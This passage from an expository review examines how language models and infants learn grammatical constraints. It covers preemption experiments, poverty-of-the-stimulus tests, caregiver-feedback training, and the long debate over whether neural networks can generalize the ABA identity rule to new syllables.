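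They made two versions of the transcripts for each of six verbs: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". One version lacked every sentence that used the verb as in "made me laugh". The other kept those sentences but lacked an equal number of other sentences with the verb. Since the verb was equally frequent in both versions, a model that learned only by entrenchment should behave the same way with either version. A model that learned by preemption should find "Tommy laughed Mary" more acceptable when the "made me laugh" sentences were missing.

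The measure was the average next-token penalty on 100 new sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" for each verb. The penalty is higher when the model assigns a sentence lower probability. Models trained on the full transcripts passed a preliminary check by giving these sentences higher penalties than their "made Mary laugh" counterparts.

The preemption effect did not appear for individual verbs. For most of the six, the incorrect sentences became slightly *less* probable when the "made me laugh" sentences were missing, the opposite of the prediction. The manipulation involved very few sentences for some verbs (15 out of about five million utterances for "smile"), and the effect for "smile" and "sneeze" changed direction in a rerun with inflections left in and words split into pieces. The reversal may not be reliable for rare verbs, but there is no consistent sign of preemption.

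Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned the two constructions resemble each other. Verbs like "boil" appear both in "she boiled the water" and in "she got the water to boil", so training on "made me laugh" might raise a model's estimate for "laughed me" too. They tested this by measuring the penalties just before and after each training step that contained a "made me laugh" sentence. The penalties for both constructions tended to move in the same direction, whereas preemption predicts that one will fall while the other rises.

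Removing the construction for all verbs (7,452 sentences) did produce a weak effect in the predicted direction. Models might learn a general lesson from many verbs at once, or the effect might arise because they no longer see anything linking the construction to "she boiled the water". A further test favours the first explanation. Wang and colleagues removed the construction only for verbs that don't normally take an object, leaving sentences like "she got the water to boil" in place, and the effect was nearly as large for most of the six verbs.

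Guo and others had reported earlier in 2026 that language models do show preemption. They measured the gap in probability between "Tommy laughed me" and "Tommy made me laugh", and found that extra training on the correct form widened it. But that training makes "Tommy made me laugh" more probable, so the gap can grow without "Tommy laughed me" becoming less acceptable. When Wang and colleagues applied the gap measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, though they had not under the direct measure.

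The experiment does not show how the models came to disfavour "Tommy laughed Mary". Each verb appeared the same number of times in both versions of the transcripts, so comparing them cannot show whether entrenchment contributed. The models also received only the words. A child who sees someone pulling faces at a laughing baby has a better idea of what a speaker could have said, and preemption may need that information.

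### Learning from related sentences

The sentences with "boil" are indirect positive evidence, since they show what the language allows in one case and suggest what it allows in another. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for such evidence without deciding beforehand what it would look like. They trained five models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them with minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

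They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's behaviour. For every training sentence, they compared the direction in which it pushed the model's weights with the direction that would strengthen the right preference on the minimal pairs. They discarded sentences that contained the construction in question and kept the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training text. For the rule that "themselves" needs a matching subject, even in a sentence with a long relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which contains "themselves" but no relative clause.

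To test whether these sentences mattered, Dai and colleagues retrained the models without them. Accuracy fell more than it did when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median gap across fifteen grammatical phenomena was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 44. These models, at least, clearly learn much from related sentences, although the largest drops tended to come in phenomena they had barely learned in the first place.

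With this method, we can't tell whether a sentence helped by making the grammatical version more probable or the ungrammatical version less probable. The results are evidence that models learn from related sentences, but not that they learn from the absence of forms.

Constraints that children acquire without seeing the crucial examples are a harder test. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that children's input is too poor to teach such constraints, so children must be born with some knowledge of grammar (the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument). In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) built a test of four such constraints. They trained language models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, mostly transcribed speech with some simple written text. For some models, they removed every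 sentence they classed as direct positive evidence, such as a question whose form shows which auxiliary verb moves to the front.

The table shows the percentage of minimal pairs that models trained on this filtered text got right; guessing would give 50%. The transformer is the kind of network behind current chatbots. The five-word model predicts each word only from counts of short word sequences.

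| Constraint | A sentence it excludes | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 50M words | Five-word model, 10M words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question formation | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55.7 | 53.8 | 60.7 |
| Islands | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68.2 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 52.8 | 65.1 | 45.3 |
| "Wanna" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7 | 84.9 | 77.4 |

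Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers score above chance on all four constraints after training on only ten million words with no direct examples. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference. Both findings count against the claim that learners need an inborn grammar to acquire these constraints.

A score above chance doesn't imply that a model has learned the constraint. The five-word model has no representation of sentence structure, yet it does better than the transformer on questions and equally well on "wanna" at ten million words. Some of these pairs must differ in short word sequences that are enough to pick the right answer. The results on islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformer clearly outperforms the five-word model on them.

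Children also improve faster. In one study of binding, they went from 57.5% correct at about age four to 89.4% at six, while the transformer reached only 73.1% with 100 million words. The figures are only roughly comparable because the children acted out sentences or answered questions about them, while the transformer was tested by comparing probabilities.

### Which parts of model training are negative evidence

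Pretraining supplies only text that somebody produced. Each training step makes the words that didn't come next less probable, but nobody has marked those words as errors, and any of them may be correct in the next sentence. A pretrained model therefore learns from positive evidence and whatever it can infer from the forms that are missing.

Training text can contain corrections. Transcripts of parents and children include reformulations, and people on the web often tell one another that a phrase is wrong. A model trained on "it's 'went', not 'goed'" gets information about an incorrect form. But the sentence describes somebody else's error, and the model learns from it as from any other text, by predicting the words.

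Developers then train chat models further using judgments of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments by giving each answer a single number as a score. The reward model then scores new answers from the chat model, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Another method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers without a reward model and adjusts the chat model's weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

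Both methods supply direct negative evidence, because they mark one output as worse than another and train the model away from it. A chat model has therefore not learned from positive evidence alone. If it continues "wo fe" with "wo", we can attribute this entirely to positive examples only if the same model did so before its feedback training. The feedback probably had little to do with syllable patterns, but it may have made the model better at following any pattern a user gives it.

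A score usually applies to a whole answer, so the model has the same credit assignment problem as a child who hears "huh?". A reward model can partly make up for this by scoring far more utterances than any parent could respond to.

### Whether feedback helped child-scale models

Several groups have given feedback to small models trained on roughly as much language as a young child hears. In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained a reward model to predict which utterances would lead a caregiver to ask for clarification, then trained language models to avoid those utterances. These models produced more grammatical utterances than models trained on input alone, but did no better on demanding tests of grammatical knowledge.

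Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, compared several kinds of feedback in the same way. They pretrained small models on up to ten million words of speech addressed to children. Their reward models learned from real conversations how caregivers respond to different utterances. One reward was for structural alignment, in which the caregiver reuses the child's sentence frame, as when a child says "I eat" and the caregiver answers "Mommy eats too". Another was for semantic contingency, in which the reply stays on the child's topic. A third kind of feedback, affective feedback, expresses warmth, as in "that's amazing!".

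The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability that a generated utterance was grammatical, relative to a model with no feedback.

| Feedback | Pretrained on 1M words | Pretrained on 10M words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgments (not significant) | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
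| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Structural alignment helped most, probably because caregivers are more likely to reuse a child's sentence frame when it is well formed. This pattern gave a learner usable information, although Marcus dismissed a similar one as an artifact of classification. Semantic contingency may have done harm because caregivers also stay on topic when they reformulate an error, so the reward model learned to favour some utterances that needed correcting.

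None of these rewards reliably improved the models' choices between minimal pairs. An artificial reward that directly targeted grammatical errors improved both these choices and the generated utterances. Accurate correction can therefore teach these models grammar, while parents' natural feedback mainly changes what the models produce. A model can raise its score by avoiding sentence types it tends to get wrong, without learning to form them. Liu and colleagues add that the tests may have missed some learning because they cover constructions that overlap only partly with the errors children make.

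Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on ten million words of family dialogue and then applied direct preference optimization with 18,000 pairs of replies to a caregiver. In each pair, one reply was the child's real one and the other was a random utterance of the same length. On new pairs, the model's preference for the real reply rose from 64.3% to 68.4%. Its score on a standard set of grammatical minimal pairs stayed at about 56%, which is unsurprising, since the rejected replies were off topic but not necessarily ungrammatical. Reinforcement learning with four other reward schemes improved neither measure.

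### The infant task

The infants in the 1999 experiments received no correction, and the test gave them positive evidence for the wrong pattern. If an infant who had heard two minutes of ABA also learned from test sentences like "wo fe fe", the infant should have become less surprised by ABB as the test went on.

Preemption doesn't apply here either. It requires two ways of saying the same thing, and "ga ti ga" doesn't mean anything, so no speaker ever chose it over "ga ti ti".

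The remaining possibility is that learners infer something from what is absent across the whole set. If the sixteen familiarization sentences had been chosen at random from all 512 possible triples, each would have had a 15 in 64 chance of containing an immediate repeat, and the chance that none of them contained one would be about 1 in 72. An ideal listener could therefore have noticed within two minutes that something was missing. But the listener would have to expect immediate repeats, and the infants had no earlier experience of this language to base that expectation on. A child learning that nobody says "she laughed me", by contrast, has years of talk about laughing to draw on.

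Kovács's puppet experiments came closer to correction, because an infant who looked to the wrong side after a word then saw the puppet appear on the other side. Even so, the seven-month-olds who heard both AAB and ABA words learned only AAB. Bilingual twelve-month-olds in the 2009 study by Kovács and Mehler, however, learned both patterns.

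## Generalizing to new syllables: why early networks failed

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues took the failure of their simple recurrent network as evidence that infants can learn in a way that this popular kind of network cannot. Within months, other researchers had published networks that seemed to pass the test. The arithmetic of a single training step shows why the original network failed and helps in judging the later ones.

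### One training step on "ga ti ga"

Jeffrey Elman introduced the simple recurrent network in 1990. Its input units represent the current syllable, its output units give a probability for each possible next syllable, and a layer of hidden units connects the two. After each syllable, the network copies the activations of the hidden units and feeds them back in along with the next syllable, and this copy is its only memory of earlier syllables.

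Suppose the network uses one-hot coding for twelve syllables: the eight from familiarization and "wo", "fe", "de" and "ko" from the test. It then has twelve input units and twelve output units. If x is the list of input activations, the hidden activations h are

h = f(Wx + Uh′)

where h′ is the copy from the previous step, W and U are tables of weights, and f squeezes each sum into a value between 0 and 1. Each output unit k has its own list of weights, v_k, from the hidden units. Its score z_k is the sum of the hidden activations, each multiplied by its weight. The probability p_k is e to the power z_k, divided by the total of the same quantity for all twelve units.

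When "ga" arrives, only the "ga" input unit is on, and the next syllable to predict is "ti". When "ti" arrives, the hidden activations combine the weights for "ti" with the copy left over from "ga", so they can differ between "ga ti" and "li ti". Now the syllable to predict is "ga". The penalty is −ln p_ga, which is the same as −z_ga plus the logarithm of that total. The first part changes only with the score for "ga", and the second part changes with every score, at a rate equal to that syllable's probability. The penalty therefore changes with each score z_k at the rate p_k − t_k, where t_k is 1 for the syllable that came next and 0 for the rest. Because z_k depends on v_k through h, the training step is

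new v_k = old v_k − η(p_k − t_k)h

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The change to each output unit's weights is the predicted probability minus the target, times the hidden activations. Many networks of the 1990s used a squared-error penalty instead, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

Suppose there are ten hidden units, all at 0.5, η is 0.1, and every syllable starts with a probability of 1/12. The score for "ga" rises by about 0.23, and the other eleven scores each fall by about 0.02. In this context, the probability of "ga" rises from 8.3% to 10.5%, and that of "wo" falls from 8.3% to 8.1%.

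### What happens to "wo"

The same step lowers the score for "na", but "na" comes next 12 times in the 144 syllables of familiarization, and each time its score rises by much more than it falls in an ordinary step. "Wo" never comes next, so its target is always 0 and the change to the weights leading to it is always −η × p_wo × h. Since the hidden activations are all positive, every one of those weights falls at every step. The decreases shrink as p_wo approaches zero, but no step reverses them.

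The input weights for "wo" never change, because each update is proportional to the activation of the "wo" input unit, which is off throughout training. When "wo" appears at test, it produces a hidden state that training has not made useful.

After "wo fe", the identity rule requires "wo", but every training step has made both "wo" and "fe" less probable. The network therefore assigns low probability to both "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and its training gives it no basis for preferring either.

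In this sense, next-token training treats words that never occur as wrong. The small downward steps for a syllable that occurs are balanced by upward ones, but a syllable that never occurs gets only the downward steps, which act like a correction repeated throughout training. The network ends up rejecting new syllables, as a learner guided by size and simplicity would, whereas the infants needed to accept them.

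Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, found this failure. They used a vocabulary of twelve letters, trained networks on ABA sequences made from six of them, and tested the networks on predicting the third item of sequences made from the other six. They tried the simple recurrent network and two more elaborate recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM, which learn to control what their memory keeps. All three learned the training sequences perfectly and scored 0% on the new letters. Random guessing among the twelve letters would have scored 8.3%. The networks did worse mostly because they predicted only letters they had seen in training.

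Untrained input weights explain only part of the failure. In another experiment, Weyde and Kopparti used all twelve letters in training but held back particular sequences, so that a network might train on "ede" and be tested on "ded". The networks learned to sort sequences into two classes from labelled examples of both, but again performed at chance on the held-back sequences. In a one-hot network, the unit for "d" at one moment is no more closely connected to the unit for "d" two steps later than to the unit for "e", so the network has to learn the rule "repeat the first item" separately for each letter.

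### Describing syllables by features

Marcus and colleagues also tried a network that described each syllable by six phonetic features, such as voicing. "Wo" activates some of the same units as the training syllables, so the network has already learned something about those units. Such a network could have passed the first infant experiment by learning the order of voiced and unvoiced consonants, but not the second, which controlled for voicing.

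That control works because the target for the voicing unit is always "voiced" in the second familiarization, so the weight updates push the network towards predicting "voiced" everywhere. At test, this bias favours "ba po ba" over "ba po po", but also "ko ga ga" over "ko ga ko". The first favoured sentence is ABA and the second is ABB, so the bias doesn't help distinguish the patterns.

Alhama and Zuidema, in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, explain the general limit using Marcus's notion of a training space, the range of feature values that appear in training. If the training items are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), then (1, 1, 0) is new but inside the space, because each of its values appeared in the same position during training. But (0, 1, 0) is outside the space, because the first feature was never 0, and a standard network would never predict this item.

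Marcus had made this argument in 1998 with an even simpler task, copying binary numbers. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains that a network trained on even numbers usually fails on odd ones, because its training examples never had a 1 as the final digit. People naturally apply the same copying operation to every digit, but a standard feedforward network, which passes its input through its layers with no memory, has no such preference.

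### A proof that some learners must fail

An argument about one network leaves open whether a larger network or a different training method would do better. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) gives an argument that covers a whole class of learners. The argument uses two-letter words in which both letters must match, but it also applies directly to ABA and ABB.

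L(D, s) is the score that a learner gives to sentence s after training on data D. The proof has four steps.

1. Define a swap that exchanges "wo" and "fe" wherever either is the third syllable, and changes nothing else. It turns "wo fe wo" into "wo fe fe".
2. The familiarization sentences contain neither syllable, so applying the swap to all of D leaves D exactly as it was.
3. Suppose the learner is indifferent to the swap, meaning that if we swap both the training data and the test sentence, the score stays the same. Then L(D, "wo fe wo") = L(swapped D, "wo fe fe").
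4. By step 2, the swapped D is just D. So L(D, "wo fe wo") = L(D, "wo fe fe").

The second step would still hold if D also contained "ga ti ti" labelled as wrong. Labelled mistakes cannot help such a learner unless they involve the new syllables, so the learner's difficulty with "wo" does not come from a lack of negative evidence. Tupper and Shahriari trained their networks on 24 matching words (AA to XX) labelled good and 48 mismatched words labelled bad, and the networks still could not tell YY from YZ. Weyde and Kopparti's networks, trained on labelled examples of both ABA and ABB, classified sequences of new letters at chance.

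The proof requires that the swap make no difference to the learner, and Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, show when neural networks meet this condition. In a feedforward network that receives all three syllables at once, with twelve one-hot units for each position, the swap exchanges two of the units for the third position. Before training, the weights leading out of those two units are drawn at random from the same distribution, so exchanging them doesn't change the probability of any particular set of starting weights.

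Suppose one network is trained on the original data and another on the swapped data, and the second starts with the first one's weights, except that those two units' weights are exchanged. Each update makes matching changes to both, so after any number of steps the second is still a relabelled copy of the first, and it scores the swapped sentence just as the first scores the original. This holds for any number of layers, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues extend it to a common form of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and to Adam, a widely used variant of the training procedure. Because the starting weights are random, any one network may happen to score "wo fe wo" higher, but there is no such tendency on average across many random starts.

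### Which premises can fail

The proof applies only if the new syllables are absent from the relevant position in all the training data. If "wo" and "fe" occurred there in the network's earlier training, the swap would change that data. Tupper and Shahriari conclude that a learner of this kind needs training on words containing nearly every letter.

The code must also make the swap a relabelling. One-hot codes do this, as do other codes whose letter vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Feature codes generally don't, because "wo" and "fe" share different features with the old syllables. Experiments with such codes have had mixed results. Tupper and Shahriari gave each letter a random combination of 26 bits, and their networks rated YY and ZZ above 0.5 but rated YZ and ZY just as highly. Brugiapaglia and colleagues switched on three random bits for each letter,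 and their networks gave matching words higher average ratings than mismatched ones, though they generalized only partly.

Even with feature codes, a network can fail to generalize. For any code with enough input units, Brugiapaglia and colleagues show how to construct two new items that have nothing in common with any training letter. A feedforward network trained in the usual way must give the same rating to a pair of these items whether the two are identical or different. The items would not normally represent letters, so the result matters less in practice, but it supports Marcus's claim that a network with feature codes cannot extend the pattern to features absent from its training.

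The remaining premise is that each position has its own input weights. This isn't true of a recurrent network, which uses the same input weights at every position. Brugiapaglia and colleagues offer a further theorem for this case, but its last step doesn't follow. They show that exchanging Y and Z in both positions makes no difference, so YY scores the same as ZZ, and YZ the same as ZY. This doesn't show that YY and YZ score alike. A recurrent network uses the same untrained weights twice when it reads YY, but two unrelated sets when it reads YZ. A network that had somehow learned to compare its memory with its input could therefore tell them apart. In their experiments, LSTMs trained with one-hot codes did not learn to do this, but the proof doesn't imply that result.

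For the network that Marcus and colleagues used, the argument still works if we apply it to the output instead. That network predicts the third syllable, and the weights leading to the "wo" output are separate from those leading out of the "wo" input. If we exchange the "wo" and "fe" outputs and leave the inputs alone, the training data do not change, since neither syllable is ever the right answer. Both sets of output weights start as random numbers, and training pushes them down in the same way. So on average the network must give "wo" and "fe" the same probability after "wo fe", however good its memory is.

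### Replies that changed the code

The proof came long after the debate it bears on. Between 1999 and 2001, several groups published networks that they believed matched the infants' performance, and each network departed from at least one of the proof's assumptions.

Michiro Negishi kept the simple recurrent network but replaced the on-off units with graded ones. He represented each syllable as two real numbers, one for where in the mouth the speaker makes the consonant and one for the height of the vowel. The network then made larger prediction errors on inconsistent test sentences than on consistent ones. Thomas Shultz used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and represented each of the three syllables as a single number. This network also made larger errors on inconsistent sentences, and Shultz later reported the same result when he coded the syllables differently.

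Graded codes might help because the same weight can copy any syllable. Suppose "ga" is 2, "ti" is 5 and "wo" is 3. To reproduce the third syllable of an ABA sentence, a network needs only a weight of 1 from the first syllable's unit. With one-hot coding, it would need to learn a separate weight for every syllable. The symmetry proof doesn't apply to graded codes, because no relabelling of units can exchange the numbers for "wo" and "fe" while leaving the other numbers alone.

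Marcus replied that a unit whose value can stand for any syllable already acts as a variable, so these models included the variables they were meant to do without. Alhama and Zuidema are not persuaded in Negishi's case, because the hidden units in a recurrent network distort each value, which prevents simple copying. Vilcu and Hadley examined Shultz's network in 2005 and found that it did not copy either. It succeeded with the original syllables but failed with ABA and ABB sentences made of other sounds, and with numbers outside the range used in training. This suggests that it had learned a relation among particular numbers, whereas an infant who had learned the identity rule should not have had that difficulty.

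### Replies that added earlier training

Mark Seidenberg and Elman pointed out that the infants had heard speech for seven months, while the 1999 network started untrained. They therefore pretrained a simple recurrent network on 120 syllables, described by phonetic features, with one output unit trained to indicate whether the current syllable was the same as the one before. They then trained the network to sort sentences into ABA and ABB. On the infants' test sentences, the output should be close to 1 for ABB and close to 0 for ABA.

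| Test sentence | Pattern | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ba po ba | ABA | 0.004 |
| ko ga ko | ABA | 0.008 |
| ba po po | ABB | 0.853 |
| ko ga ga | ABB | 0.622 |

The network separated the patterns, but it had far more help than the infants. It was pretrained with a label for every pair of syllables, then trained on sentences of both patterns, labeled by pattern. The sentence labels probably mattered less than the pretraining, since Weyde and Kopparti found that one-hot networks trained with labels alone perform at chance on new letters. Like the infants, the network could have succeeded by checking only whether the last two syllables matched.

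Marcus objected that the system still contained a rule, because the teacher that supplied the feedback had to apply "if x equals y, output 1, otherwise 0" to every possible syllable. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, answered that training a network to sort sentences doesn't put a rule inside it. They had meant to show that the regularities in the sentences were enough for the task, not to explain how babies come to detect them. Marcus agreed that the network did not implement a rule, but argued that the whole system did because it included the teacher.

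Alhama and Zuidema agree with Seidenberg and Elman that a network does not become a rule system by learning from a signal that a rule can describe. But they share Marcus's concern about the source of the signal, since nothing in the infant experiment supplied it. If infants can perceive for themselves whether two syllables match, a model has to explain that ability. Weyde and Kopparti add that other researchers failed to recreate the network's result.

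Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin avoided such labels. They gave the infants' sentences to an existing network that had learned to find word boundaries in speech addressed to children. The network's hidden activations differed enough between consistent and inconsistent sentences for a statistical procedure to separate them. The network was also better at picking out the words of inconsistent sentences (80%, against 75% for consistent ones), which they thought would make the inconsistent sentences stand out to infants.

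Marcus dismissed the separation as nearly guaranteed because the test had only four different sentences and the network had eighty hidden units. Even in three dimensions, a flat surface can divide four points into any two groups if the points don't lie in a single plane, so with eighty dimensions the procedure could hardly fail. Christiansen and Curtin had not shown that the difference between 80% and 75% was statistically reliable. They had also removed the quarter-second pauses between words, so the network was solving a problem the infants did not have.

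### A reply that kept learning during the test

Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, produced the most interesting counterexample. They trained eight networks on ABA sentences and eight on ABB sentences, using one-hot coding and no feedback. Each network had separate input and output units for the test syllables and an extra layer between the input and hidden units. At test, they froze the weights from the extra layer to the hidden units and let the other weights keep learning during ten passes over each test sentence.

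The frozen weights preserve what the network has learned about the order of items. As the network goes over "wo fe wo", the free weights adjust until "wo" affects the frozen part much as, say, "ga" did, and "fe" much as "ti" did, so the sentence resembles "ga ti ga". The networks' predictions were closer to the actual next syllable for consistent sentences than for inconsistent ones (p = 0.0004 on one measure and 0.0002 on another).

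Marcus conceded that the 1999 paper had misdescribed an earlier version of this model as needing examples of acceptable sentences in the new vocabulary. He then raised three objections. The result depended on how one read the output, since the syllable the network predicted most strongly sometimes fit ABA and sometimes ABB. The network also needed ten passes over each sentence and an outside mechanism to decide which weights to freeze, and he doubted that an infant could do either in the time available.

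For his third objection, Marcus trained the model on ABA, gave it "wo fe wo" for two trials, and then compared "fe wo fe" with "fe wo wo". A learner who knew the rule should treat "fe wo fe" as the familiar pattern, but the model predicted it less well than "fe wo wo", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes third. He took this to mean that the model translates one set of words into another without extracting a rule. It is a good test because it can distinguish rule learning from this kind of translation, which the original experiment could not, but Marcus noted that nobody knew how infants would respond to it.

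This model was trained without labels or sentences of the wrong pattern. At test it learned from both patterns, as the infants could have. The symmetry proof doesn't apply to it because it also learns from the test sentences, which contain "wo" and "fe". Whether this is a fair model of the infants depends on whether they learn a new vocabulary within a few seconds of hearing it. Alhama and Zuidema credit the model with showing that generalization may require continued learning on only some of the weights, but they see no reason for the network to treat test syllables as a separate domain before it has heard them.

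In 2002, Altmann dropped the frozen weights and instead pretrained the network on 10,000 sentences from a small artificial version of English. The network again predicted consistent sentences better, but it still went over each test item several times.

### Networks with a comparison built in

Other groups gave their networks a way to compare syllables. Shastri and Chang's network had a unit for each of the three positions, and the training signal switched on the unit for every position where the current syllable occurred. For "le di le", the units for positions one and three were both on whenever "le" was present. That signal identifies the repeat, so it is effectively a label. Gasser and Colunga built in units that respond to sameness and difference. Dominey and Ramus's first recurrent network had no such mechanism and did not match the infants. It succeeded once they added a memory for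 the last five syllables and a component that checked each new syllable against them.

These models are consistent with Marcus's 1999 claim that the difficulty lay with the popular kinds of neural network, not with neural networks in general. He said that Shastri and Chang's model represented variables through the timing of its activity.

The table shows which networks received help that the infants did not.

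| Model | Main change | Labels for sameness or pattern | Wrong pattern before the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negishi | Graded features | No | No |
| Shultz | One number per syllable | No | No |
| Seidenberg and Elman | Pretraining on same and different | Yes, in both stages | Yes |
| Christiansen and Curtin | Earlier training on word boundaries | No | No |
| Altmann and Dienes | Learning continues at test | No | No |
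| Shastri and Chang | Units for positions | Yes, the training signal marks repeats | No |

Only two of the counterexamples depended on negative or labelled examples, so an objection on that ground does not apply to most of them. The rest changed the input encoding or gave the network more to learn from.

### What counted as success

The two sides also used different tests. Shultz and Negishi measured the size of errors, Dominey and Ramus measured how quickly the right output became active, and Seidenberg and Elman read the response from a single output unit. Marcus and colleagues reported only that their network could not distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and Alhama and Zuidema note that it is unclear how they judged this. Without a common measure, we cannot rank the models.

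More seriously, most of these tests show only that a network responds differently to two sets of sentences. A network can do that without having learned that the first item equals the third, and the infant data are ambiguous in the same way. Weyde and Kopparti expect a network that has learned the rule from clean examples to predict the third item correctly every time. A small but reliable difference in error would not meet this stricter standard, but it is uncertain whether the infants would have met it either.

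Alhama and Zuidema also criticize Marcus's side. Saying that infants store the three syllables as X, Y and Z and learn that X equals Z describes what they learn, but not how they learn it from the sentences. If the variables and the relation "equals" are supplied in advance, the task is almost trivial. The network models at least included a learning procedure, even where it failed.

The limits the proof identifies apply to particular combinations of network, code and training, and later researchers looked for combinations that avoid them. For example, in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues trained networks without built-in symbols to learn ABA from positive examples alone.

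## Representing sameness: changes that let networks generalize

A network that has learned nothing about "wo" or "fe" has to copy an earlier item, whatever it is, to continue "wo fe" with "wo". To tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", it has to detect whether two items match, whatever they are. A network may be able to do one of these but not the other.

The symmetry proof by Tupper and Shahriari exchanges "wo" and "fe" in the third position only, which turns the ABA sentence "wo fe wo" into the ABB sentence "wo fe fe". A learner of ABA must respond differently after that exchange, but it should ignore an exchange in every position, because "fe wo fe" is also an ABA sentence. One-hot networks with separate weights for each position respond the same way on average after either exchange, since nothing connects the unit for "wo" in first position to the unit for "wo" in third. Since 2018, researchers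 have found several ways to make that connection.

### Building the comparison in

After their ordinary networks scored 0% at predicting ABA sequences of new letters, Weyde and Kopparti added units with fixed connections that each compute |x − y|, the absolute difference between two inputs. Comparing two one-hot letters from a vocabulary of twelve takes twelve such units, and another unit adds up their outputs. The total is 0 if the letters match and 2 if they differ, because different letters have their 1s in different positions and so make two of the twelve units output 1.

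For "wo fe wo", the totals are 2 for the first and second items, 0 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. For "wo fe fe", they are 2, 2 and 0. Any other syllables in the same pattern give the same totals, so whatever the network learns about the totals from "ga ti ga" also applies to "wo fe wo". The proof no longer holds because exchanging "wo" and "fe" in third position changes the totals.

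The networks' performance depended on how much of the solution Weyde and Kopparti built into them. The table gives accuracy on new letters, where chance is 50% on the first task and about 8% on the second.

| What the network receives | Telling ABA from ABB | Predicting the third item of ABA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No comparison units | 50% | 0% |
| Separate differences, as extra inputs | 50–65% | 0–16% |
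| Totals, as extra inputs | 75% | 0–18% |
| Totals, added to the hidden layer | 100% | 0–20% |
| Totals, plus connections back to the vocabulary | not applicable | 100% |

The networks in the fourth row classified every new sequence correctly, but most of them never predicted a new letter. A network may have learned that the third item equals the first and still have no way to find the output unit for that item. The connections in the last row solve this by raising the probability of whichever earlier item the network predicts will recur. Weyde and Kopparti could not explain why the totals worked so much better in the hidden layer than as inputs.

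In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) found that larger networks and more training data did not solve the problem, even on the simpler task of deciding whether two strings of binary digits were identical. Every digit took both values during training, so untrained input weights could not explain the low scores. With three-digit strings, an ordinary feedforward network scored 55% with one hidden layer and 61% with five. With ten-digit strings, it never scored above 68%, even when it trained on 95% of the data.

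In their next paper, Kopparti and Weyde (2020), in *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations*, replaced the fixed units with ordinary ones. Two ordinary hidden units can compute |x − y| between them if one has weights of +1 and −1, the other has −1 and +1, and each outputs zero when its sum is negative. Kopparti and Weyde added a penalty to training that grows as the weights move away from these values:

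λ × the sum of (w − d)²

where w is a weight, d is its default value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay is the same penalty with every default set to zero. It treats all the inputs alike, which is why the symmetry proof still holds with weight decay. The new penalty pairs each digit in one string with its counterpart in the other, so the proof fails.

Accuracy on new strings of three, ten and thirty digits rose from 50–55% to 100%. The comparison is now only a default, so training can override it if the data require something else. Only the strongest penalty tested interfered with a second task that the network learned at the same time.

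### Memory and a changing vocabulary

Alhama and Zuidema (2018), in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, gave a network less direct help, based on what infants might bring to the experiment. They used an echo state network, a recurrent network in which only the output weights are trained and the rest are random and fixed. The network received each syllable as a set of phonetic features and predicted the features of the next one. The syllable closest to the prediction counted as its answer.

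In an ordinary recurrent network, the trace of the first syllable gets mixed with the second. Alhama and Zuidema therefore arranged the hidden units as a delay line, a series of layers in which each layer copies the one before. Two steps later, the features of the first syllable are nearly unchanged.

Alhama and Zuidema tried 600 combinations of settings for each pattern and ran each combination sixteen times, to match the sixteen infants. After training on ABA, about 11% of the combinations gave significantly better predictions for new ABA sentences than for new ABB ones, compared with 1.5% without the delay line. But even the best combinations rarely predicted the right syllable more than 12% of the time. A network can therefore reliably respond differently to two patterns without being able to apply the rule for either. They suggest that the infants' abilities may have been overestimated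 for the same reason.

They then trained the network in a hundred rounds. After each round, they replaced one A syllable and one B syllable with new ones and continued training from the existing weights. Accuracy on new syllables became high for both ABA and ABB. Without the delay line, the same training left accuracy close to zero for ABA and mostly around 20% for ABB.

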